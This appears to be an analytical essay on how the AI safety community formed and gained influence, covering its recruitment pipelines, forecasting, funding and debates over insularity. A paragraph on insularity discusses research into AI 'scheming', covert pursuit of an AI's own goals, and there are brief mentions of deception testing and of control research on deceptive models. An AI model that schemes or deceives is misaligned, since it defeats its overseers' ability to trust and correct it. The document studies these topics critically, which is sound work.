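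The experts had excellent access to government. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee in the White House. The engineer Jerome Wiesner, one of its first eighteen members, had concluded from an official study that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life in a nuclear war. He became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recruited analysts from RAND. The experts also wrote for the public, and a collection of essays on arms control, first published as a journal issue in 1960, sold out a printing of 20,000 copies. They put their case to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences and in a joint study group that met for ten years from 1965.

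When President Nixon proposed a missile defence system called Safeguard in 1969, scientists testified against it in Congress. Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about ninety percent of the scientists who normally spoke in public opposed such systems. The Senate approved Safeguard anyway, by one vote. Three years later the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each superpower to two defended sites. But an accompanying agreement on offensive missiles did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the arsenals kept growing. In 1973 Nixon abolished his science advisory committee, some of whose members had publicly opposed his policies.

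Adler credits the experts with the ideas that became the basis for negotiations, but the notes to the study list other Soviet reasons for signing, including fear of America's technological lead, a wish to make parity official and the hope of saving money. *The purposes of arms control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty's supporters combined the aims of disarmament, stability and national advantage. The experts' influence probably explains the treaty's content better than it explains why the two governments signed. Cross reports that critics of the whole literature similarly think it overstates experts' influence and takes their access for granted.

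The strategists' theory has a mixed record too. According to the historian James Cameron, its best-known author, Thomas Schelling, thought by 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks". The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The theory predicted that an arms race would follow, but that same year the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* calls this the largest numerical reduction in any nuclear arms treaty. Russia later gave the US withdrawal as a reason for developing new missiles.

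A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, recommends Adler's study as evidence that experts can influence powerful institutions through strategic action, and describes the arms controllers as "in many ways similar to the EA community". However, the arms controllers had a great advantage because presidents had invited them in.

### The biologists at Asilomar

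In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Biologists observed the moratorium, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it.

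The biologists at Asilomar agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary laboratory bench, riskier work needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the most dangerous experiments would wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for much of their research and could withhold grants, so the biologists did not have to persuade Congress. In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. It began to relax the guidelines a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

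The biologists were also able to continue their research, as most of them wanted. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a paper on the debate over AI risk, notes that the conference combined a voluntary moratorium and safety guidelines with a recommendation that research continue. The biologists were less successful at keeping the decision among scientists. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months. The NIH guidelines were voluntary for private companies. The organisers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was by then secretly applying genetic engineering to them.

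*Bridging the Gap* (2021) uses Asilomar and the ABM campaign to argue that experts on technology have more influence when they cooperate. AI researchers have tried to repeat Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same site, and several thousand researchers signed the resulting Asilomar AI Principles. Belfield records that over a dozen other sets of principles followed, but no funder could enforce them as the NIH had enforced its guidelines. When the institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading company stopped. An AI company that pauses alone may lose customers and investors, whereas Berg's colleagues were mostly academics who stood to lose a few months' work.

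### Foundations that built whole fields

Molecular biology owed a good deal to philanthropy. From 1932 Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme, paid physicists and chemists to work on biological problems, and in 1938 he named the new field. The Ford Foundation helped RAND become an independent organisation in 1948. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired RAND's board and later led the foundation, was the first chairman of the official study that changed Wiesner's mind about nuclear defence. In the 1950s and 1960s Ford spent hundreds of millions of dollars on university centres for the study of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Soviet bloc, partly because the US government needed people who understood those regions.

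Taillandier and colleagues place effective altruism partly in this tradition of philanthropists who trained elites and shaped new fields of expertise. A foundation that pays for professorships, fellowships and journals may wait twenty years before it has specialists whom officials will consult, and it cannot be sure what they will advise. Some Asia scholars who had studied with Ford Foundation funding, for example, became prominent critics of the Vietnam War.

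Effective altruists have been more willing to overrule specialists. Taillandier and colleagues describe how Max Dalton, later the director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, studied neglected tropical diseases. Campaigners had introduced that label to distinguish leprosy, dengue and other diseases from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Dalton counted those three as neglected too, arguing that they met all the same criteria, especially as they were still underfunded compared with other diseases. That may have been a better way to choose a charity, but it replaced the specialists' criterion with a donor's.

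### Five conditions for persuasion, in 2020 and 2026

Cross drew on earlier research to group the conditions that help epistemic communities persuade under five headings. Belfield applied them to AI in 2020 and found all five broadly favourable. Most of the underlying research consists of single case studies, many of them about European or environmental policy, and nobody has worked out how much each condition matters. Belfield was also assessing the whole AI community, and the conditions are less favourable for the smaller AI safety network in 2026.

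**Uncertainty and salience.** Experts have more influence when an issue is hard to understand and politically prominent. Belfield expected AI to remain both but thought the sense of crisis might fade with its novelty. Instead, that sense grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so this condition now favors experts more than before. It may not help them much, though, because Cross argues that uncertainty is a weaker cause of expert influence than other scholars have assumed.

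**Access to decision-makers.** In 2020 AI researchers could reach senior people in companies and governments, and Belfield expected this to last. It has lasted in Britain and the European Union, where public bodies employ AI safety specialists. Access has weakened in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. It now depends heavily on which officials are in charge there, since members of the Trump administration have publicly attacked effective altruism.

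**A coherent policy field** has respected numbers, a problem that is not purely social, and goals that fit the way institutions already work. Belfield could point to data on bias and error rates, but warned that opponents of autonomous weapons had no casualty figures to show. AI safety has a similar gap. Researchers can test whether a model helps with hacking or deceives its users, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. Testing and incident reporting resemble existing rules for aviation and nuclear power, and Hatz finds that scholars who make that comparison are fairly optimistic. A worldwide ban has no such precedent, so modest proposals meet this condition but the most ambitious ones do not.

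Experts have the most influence during **an early or technical phase**, while the terms of a debate are open and nobody knows what a change of policy will cost. Belfield predicted that the terms would become fixed and the subject more political, and this has happened. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI, companies can estimate their compliance costs, and technology investors pay for election campaigns against further regulation. Of the five conditions, this one has weakened most. As Belfield also expected, new capabilities still raise questions that no law has settled, so specialists still have some opportunities to influence policy early.

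Belfield thought that people who wanted companies and governments to take AI's effects seriously were more united than their opponents, and doubted only whether this would last. The opponents have since organised. AI safety researchers disagree about whether to join the leading companies or shut them down, and many AI ethics researchers reject the safety researchers' priorities altogether. Safety researchers have become more credible as prominent computer scientists have endorsed their concerns, but less united. Adler's study suggests that a divided coalition can still succeed, because the arms controllers were also a set of factions with common opponents. *Bridging the Gap* similarly recommends an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI, in which people support the same policy for different reasons.

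### Where the comparison fails

The atomic scientists built the bomb for a government that owned the laboratories and the weapons, and that could have put both under international control without asking a company. But private firms build the most advanced AI and employ many of the people who warn about it. Hatz lists this among the main differences between the two cases, along with the speed of AI progress and the lack of a shared experience comparable to Hiroshima.

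The physical remedy is also harder to apply to AI. Inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and radioactive. Advanced computer chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since few firms can make them, but they are harder to detect. A trained model is a file, so anyone who steals it can copy it. Hatz's review also includes work by more hopeful researchers, who think inspectors could manage the problem if governments developed the methods in advance.

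AI researchers have some power that the physicists lacked because they work for private firms. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. Belfield attributes such successes to a shortage of skilled workers, which made employees hard to replace. Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16% of those working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. But employees who rely on a company for their salary and shares also have a reason to play down its risks, and non-disclosure agreements can keep them quiet after they leave.

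Rotblat could not start his own bomb project after he quit the Manhattan Project. But several people who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety, founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors.

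## How forums, career advice and forecasting recruit and train specialists

The atomic scientists already had careers in physics when they took up politics, but few established researchers worried about AI in the 2000s. Effective altruists and rationalists therefore set out to recruit and train specialists themselves. Their student reading groups, forums, careers advisers, courses and grants now help people move into policy jobs. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, began studying this community in 2022. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on the risks of AI, then takes a job building language models.

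### From a reading group to a policy job

A student who prefers government to industry would start in much the same way. Other students run the campus groups, which typically accept anyone who is curious. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed named the books that became the community's canon, *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Most of the recruits Ahmed's team noticed had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments.

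Between meetings the student reads LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone can post and readers vote on posts. A good post can get an unknown student noticed. The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, hosts technical work on alignment, or making AI systems act in accordance with human values. It is more selective. According to Transformer, new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in the field is not enough.

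People often go next to 80,000 Hours, which gives one-to-one careers advice. In 2025 it narrowed its focus to AGI, which it thought AI companies could plausibly develop by 2030. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 counts 50 staff, 12 of whom advise people, run the job board or headhunt for employers. Applicants for advice answer two substantive questions, about which problems they think most pressing and which careers they are considering. The head of the advising team wrote in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that people not primarily interested in AI would face a higher bar for getting a call. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* reports the organisation's own count of more than 3,000 significant changes of career plan, though a new plan does not always lead to a new job.

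Formal training comes next. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses on AI safety and governance, and GovAI runs fellowships for people who want to do policy research. The best-known technical programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's.

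The EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of BlueDot's 2022 cohort work full-time in AI safety, and Longterm Wiki reports that 78% of MATS alumni do alignment work. Neither figure shows how much the training contributed, because applicants already want this work and selective programmes pick those most likely to find it. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a better test of the training's effect.

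A graduate of such a course may need money to live on while looking for a post. The Long-Term Future Fund, which effective altruists run, makes grants to individuals as well as organisations. Its December 2021 report highlights $50,000 for John Wentworth's alignment research, a grant the fund recommended to a private donor. It also describes an $18,000 grant to Nicholas Whitaker for blogging and movement-building between longtermism and Progress Studies, a community interested in the causes of scientific and economic progress. The fund manager thought closer links between the two would help with recruitment, among other things.

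Getting hired is the last and hardest step. 80,000 Hours advertises jobs at AI companies, government bodies and think tanks, and some people who want to work in Washington first take a fellowship such as Horizon. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, writes that applicants with great credentials still fail because the roles often require "high context" in effective altruism or AI safety. Students pick up that context on the forums and courses, so employers who look for it favour people who have used them. A contributor to *New talent is coming to AI safety* described organisations as selective enough to hire the top 1% of talented applicants.

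80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* nevertheless calls this kind of work badly neglected because one good hour of it can enable many hours of direct work, though this holds only if the recruits find jobs. Barnes points out that organisations may lack the managers to absorb more people, in which case another hundred applicants would mostly compete for the same jobs. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* raises a separate concern that recruits may burn out or lose touch with people outside the field.

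### What Ahmed and colleagues found

Ahmed and colleagues studied how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain the AI safety community. They started from the grants of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and looked at who did AI safety work. They then examined online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one epistemic community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

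Online community-building includes forums and career advice. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described repeatedly meeting people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Others were drawn by the money, including computer science professors who used FTX Future Fund money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Ahmed also said that forum users sometimes proposed omitting or playing down a project's connection with effective altruism, and Ahmed contrasted this with the disclosures that accompany tobacco-funded research.

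At the research site, members post work on the forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts because they think the matter is urgent. On Overthink, Ahmed objected that the community's terms are too vague for anyone to point to measurable signs that a system has become safer. Forecasting raises a similar difficulty because it requires knowledge of events that nobody has observed. Ahmed also described polling organisations within the community that survey the public about whether AI will kill everyone and pass the percentages to journalists and policymakers. Ahmed did not call this a distortion, because established institutions had long worked the same way.

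Prize competitions offer outsiders money to join the debate about AI. Future Fund (2022) promised between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI, including how likely humans were to lose control of it. FTX went bankrupt less than two months after the announcement. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a 2023 successor that divided $225,000 among six winning entries. These prizes suggest that the community was open to changing its views. But entrants had to address the funder's own questions, about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, so critics who thought those were the wrong questions had little reason to enter.

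Ahmed and colleagues explain how the AI safety community's beliefs spread and why its members find them credible, but their study cannot show whether the beliefs are true. Much of their description would also fit economics, which has its own canon, mentors and prizes. They chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so they could not show that the AI safety community is more tightly knit than the AI ethics community.

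### How forecasts reach policymakers

Officials like numerical estimates, and forecasters can give them even for events that have never happened. Forecasters earn credibility through their record on questions that have since been resolved. Many tournaments use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, and the lowest average wins. *Programming Prescience* (2026) describes a quarterly contest for forecasting bots on a platform that also hosts human tournaments. Human experts write the questions and specify how each will resolve, and the platform ranks entrants by accuracy and divides $50,000 among them.

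No tournament can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to be useful. The Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2021* report describes a plan to instead reward forecasters for coming close to the median forecast of a separate group. The method encourages forecasters to consider what other careful people would conclude, but the two groups can agree and still be wrong.

A similar tournament in 2022 included both specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term questions. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, while the median AI specialist put it at about 3%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Of the specialists, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

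Such numbers reach governments mainly through people. Rationalists popularised "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked participants in turn for theirs at one of his AI forums. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

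Journalists also pass on the community's views. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says philanthropic funders pay to place journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and worries that some arrive already sharing the community's assumptions. Ahmed also estimates that about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety, which could lead readers to mistake their views for the consensus.

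Policymakers have adopted forecasting as a method more readily than any particular probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes forecasting in its chapter on risk assessment, and uses the term to cover studying usage data and trends as well as predicting AI capabilities. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate when their models will reach a higher tier of risk, and lets them draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models defines a catastrophic risk by the number of casualties and the cost of the damage, without estimating its likelihood.

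A forecast also has to bear on a decision that somebody is about to make. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* gives the example of whether alignment researchers should prepare for a fast or a slow transition to powerful AI. Its author found decision-makers in effective altruism quite willing to use forecasts, but thought there were too few good questions and too little time spent on them. Legislators have less opportunity to check whether a figure such as "ten per cent" comes from a calculation, a survey or a hunch. The source can matter, since in the 2022 tournament the people with the best records gave the lower estimates.

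### How many people work in the field

A count in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time-equivalent AI safety workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same analyst had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022. For the new count, the analyst found 115 organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on AI safety. A curve fitted to the data from 2010 to 2025 shows the technical workforce growing by 21% a year. Much of the apparent fivefold rise in non-technical workers since 2022 probably comes from a longer list of organisations, because the new data fit fairly steady growth from 2010 onwards.

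The estimates are too low in some places and too high in others. The count includes 10 technical workers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number nearer 18 and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The technical table lists Apart Research twice and omits many academics who do safety research but don't belong to a safety organisation.

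Being included in the count is poor evidence that someone belongs to a movement. The non-technical list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, who are officials enforcing a law, and 15 at the AI Now Institute, which has often criticised the focus on existential risk. The field is also small compared with the industry it hopes to restrain. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025.

### The dispute over insularity

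*Whose Safety?* (2026), drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, calls AI safety a "dynamic, yet insular" community. Celia Ford, a journalist at Transformer, argues in more detail that the field is insular. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that safety researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing at the main machine learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Reputation often takes the place of formal credentials. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants to a new research group, told Ford it was much easier to take on someone he already knew.

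These habits weaken the research. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, keep rediscovering existing methods. In 2025 a group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language experiments of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into the animals' signs. The 2025 group noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the scheming papers and already believed that superintelligence might be near. The group took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted more rigorous evidence.

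Universities are partly responsible for the field's isolation. Krueger told Ford that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", so people who worried about it had to find money and colleagues elsewhere. Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Most machine learning researchers now post papers before review, so AI safety researchers who do the same are less unusual than a comparison with biology or physics suggests.

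The forums also publish their critics. Krueger posted his complaints about the field on LessWrong, where Holden Karnofsky had published his critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. Ford's article criticising the field appeared in a publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the field's largest funder.

Readers who replied to the article on Transformer thought much of it was out of date. They wrote that most MATS scholars publish at a major conference, that BlueDot advertises on LinkedIn to reach outsiders, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants to draw in academics and could fund only half the projects it wanted to. They gave no data, and at least some of them worked in the field. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to their wariness of a religious recruiter, but she agreed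 that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" among students.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) provides better evidence against groupthink. It draws on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, who were more divided on important questions than an outsider might suppose. But when they were asked about the community's mistakes, one of the most common answers was that it was too insular, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out.

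The second Transformer article, from 2026, argues that the field spent years talking privately to researchers, executives and officials, and so has few allies among voters who fear for their jobs or their children. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He considers expert credibility one of the field's strongest assets and fears that a broad coalition would drop existential risk in favour of more popular causes. But he accepts that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are on the inside and everyone else.

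Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University has proposed a code of research norms for checking experts' work without replacing the experts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) sets out eight principles and a scoring system for journals, funders and laboratories. It allows four levels of disclosure for results that are dangerous to publish or commercially confidential.

Navaie also examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainties, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only person who classified them. The pilot included no papers from other areas of AI, so it cannot show whether alignment researchers check one another's work less than other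 AI researchers do. Any laboratory that adopts the code alone would take on extra work that its competitors avoid, so Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem for institutions to solve.

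## How philanthropic money built the field

A handful of rich donors have supplied most of the money for AI safety courses, fellowships and research groups. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has given far more than the rest. Its staff made AI a priority in 2015 and 2016, when the same money could have bought malaria nets. They based this decision on a simple test and a good deal of personal judgement.

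### Malaria nets or AI safety

Effective altruists usually compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours has published a version in which the three multiply together:

- Importance: the good done by solving 1% of a problem.
- Tractability: the percentage of the problem that a 1% rise in spending would solve.
- Neglectedness: the percentage by which one more dollar raises spending.

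The product is the good one more dollar would do. Neglected problems score well because a dollar is a larger share of a small budget.

The Against Malaria Foundation has raised $1,143,014,239 and funded 473,725,399 nets, according to its page *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). At that average of $2.41 a net, a $1 million donation could buy about 415,000 nets. Most nets do not prevent a death, and at $5,000 per life saved, the donation would save 200 people.

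For AI safety, the donor needs figures that nobody has measured. Suppose AI has a 3% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, which was the median specialist's estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Suppose also that the field spends $1 billion a year and that doubling this for one year would remove 1% of the risk.

- Expected deaths: 8 billion × 0.03 = 240 million.
- Expected lives saved by doubling the spending: 240 million × 0.01 = 2.4 million.
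- The donor's share: $1 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.001, which makes 2,400 lives.

On these assumptions, money spent on AI safety is expected to save twelve times as many lives as the same amount spent on nets, but other assumptions reverse the result. The table shows the expected number of lives saved by spending $1 million on AI safety, compared with 200 for nets. The last column uses the superforecasters' median estimate.

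| Share of the risk removed by doubling spending | 3% chance of extinction | 0.4% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,400 | 320 |
| 0.1% | 240 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 24 | 3 |

For a donor who counts only people now alive, the deciding factor is tractability, or how much of the danger money can remove. Reasonable people could differ about that by a factor of a hundred, whereas the two groups of forecasters differ about the danger itself by a factor of 7.5. Some think the research could backfire. Neglectedness also matters. If the field spent only $10 million a year, the same gift would do a hundred times as much good on the same assumptions, which helps explain why AI safety looked so attractive to donors when hardly anyone else was funding it.

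If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives instead of eight billion, the lowest figure in the table rises more than a millionfold, from 3 to 4 million. So a longtermist hardly needs to know how much the money helps, as long as it does more good than harm.

Coefficient Giving has never allocated its whole budget by this arithmetic. It divides its money among several moral outlooks, a policy it calls worldview diversification, and still pays for mosquito nets. In November 2026 it raised its commitments to GiveWell's recommended charities to $4.5 billion for 2026–2028, including $2 billion for an expanded malaria programme (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

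### From a cause to a grant

The test helps donors choose a field, but not which applicant to fund. At Coefficient Giving, a grant investigator studies a proposal and judges whether it would do enough good per dollar to clear the organisation's bar. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the reasoning as "marginalist". An extra dollar should do about the same good in every fund, and if it would do more in one, money should move there until the difference disappears.

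According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The organisation recently approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff who expect powerful AI within a few years have good reason to hurry, but short investigations leave less time to find the flaws in a plan.

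### Karnofsky's change of mind

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell told the Singularity Institute why he would not recommend a grant to it. He agreed with many of its most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity. But he knew little about AI research, so he looked to people who "ought to know better" and found that few of them endorsed the institute. Taillandier and colleagues quote his reasoning that staff with rare insight should have been able to turn it into impressive achievements or affiliations. He published a critique of the institute on LessWrong in 2012.

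Open Philanthropy reversed the decision in 2015 after what it called a "shallow investigation", made up of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had publicly warned of catastrophic risks. Karnofsky said he reconsidered because of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's open letter. He now thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the danger than Bostrom and the institute's staff. In 2016 he made AI a major priority and put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He also wrote that he hoped to recognise the next such cause faster.

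The lack of expert support, which had counted against the institute in 2011, was treated by 2016 as a sign that the subject was neglected. That is a reason for doubt, because an unfounded fear would also lack expert support. The investigators had also talked mainly to people who were already worried. But the open letter was evidence, which Karnofsky had lacked in 2011, that established AI researchers thought the problem worth studying.

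Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, was sceptical at the time. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his colleagues had accepted a low probability because the outcome would be so large, and that their early bets had "aged really well". AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2016, which vindicates the decision to take it seriously but is weaker evidence that the grants have made it safer.

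### Judgement in place of expertise

To examine how effective altruists decide what to fund, Taillandier and colleagues combined three studies they had begun separately. They drew on documents, observation and 217 interviews.

| Case | Period | Original interviews | Interviews added for the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected tropical diseases | 2013–2017 | 55 | 5 |
| Cultured meat, grown from animal cells | 2010–2023 | 76 | 20 |
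| AI safety, from a study of transhumanism | 2016–2021 | 46 | 15 |

Donors' best evidence was on tropical diseases, and it sometimes showed that they were wrong. In 2012 Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming pills after reviewers found significant errors in the underlying figures. In 2022 a leading deworming charity lost its place among GiveWell's top charities.

Donors funded cultured meat when the product barely existed. One promoter expected it to reach competitive prices in about a decade, but Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA group, thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic. The group called its own cost-effectiveness estimate for one cultured-meat charity "too speculative" but still considered the work promising. A scientist working on cultured meat complained of "dogmatic thinking" among effective altruists, but added that they had brought in a lot of money.

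Donors to AI safety thought the experts they needed did not exist yet, so they trusted their own judgement and paid universities and institutes to produce them. The researchers they hoped to attract had reasons to stay away. A computer science professor said that moving into AI safety would mean losing research funding and supporting fewer students. A graduate student had found the arguments for AI safety hard to reconcile with machine learning, but was eventually persuaded by ethical arguments about future populations.

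Taillandier and colleagues conclude that seemingly rigid tests leave plenty of room for a donor's intuitions and values. Their interviews support this well, but the researchers did not compare effective altruists with other philanthropists, who may rely on intuition at least as much. Their three cases also suggest that errors may last longer in AI safety, because a donor who overestimates the value of alignment research may not find out for decades. A trial can show sooner that a pill works less well than expected.

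The paper states that Open Philanthropy gave $211 million to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI between 2016 and 2023, out of a little over $270 million for AI safety research. The $211 million figure is almost certainly wrong. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the centre's main grant at $11,955,246 over five years, and the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* gives a total of just over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022. Open Philanthropy also gave a partner organisation $705,000 for work with the centre, $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and $500,000 for interns. These grants bring the total to about $20 million, so the paper's figure may have a misplaced decimal point. The mistake does not affect the paper's argument about judgement, but repeating the figure would greatly exaggerate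 one university's share.

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the FTX Future Fund that February, with William MacAskill as an adviser. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million within a year, and it gave dozens of outsiders their own budgets for recommending grants. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other longtermist causes.

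FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and some grantees had already hired people or made plans based on them. FTX's new managers also set out to recover money that had already been paid out, so that it could go to the company's customers. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it reassessed how much it could afford to support. Many of the fund's former grantees had no other funder of that size to apply to.

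### Spending in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, after committing $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be deceptive, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is to receive $68 million over three years.

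No other donor whose main concern is catastrophic risk from AI gives nearly as much. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists several smaller funds, one of which makes grants of between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals and new projects.

Some larger sums are for other purposes. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reports a commitment made partly in response to unemployment caused by AI. The foundation also funds medical research. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a pooled fund for work on democracy, workers' rights, journalism and education. The fund's priorities are closer to AI ethics, and its $18 million is less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI this year.

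Much more money may follow, since Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and pays for them to work in newsrooms. Its *Fellowship* describes three months of training followed by nine months at a host such as TIME or CBS News. The fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, shows that Tarbell has received $25,993,457 since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of this and Tallinn 8%.

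Tarbell has also begun to fund newsrooms directly. It has pledged to spend $10 million on journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make for the American broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

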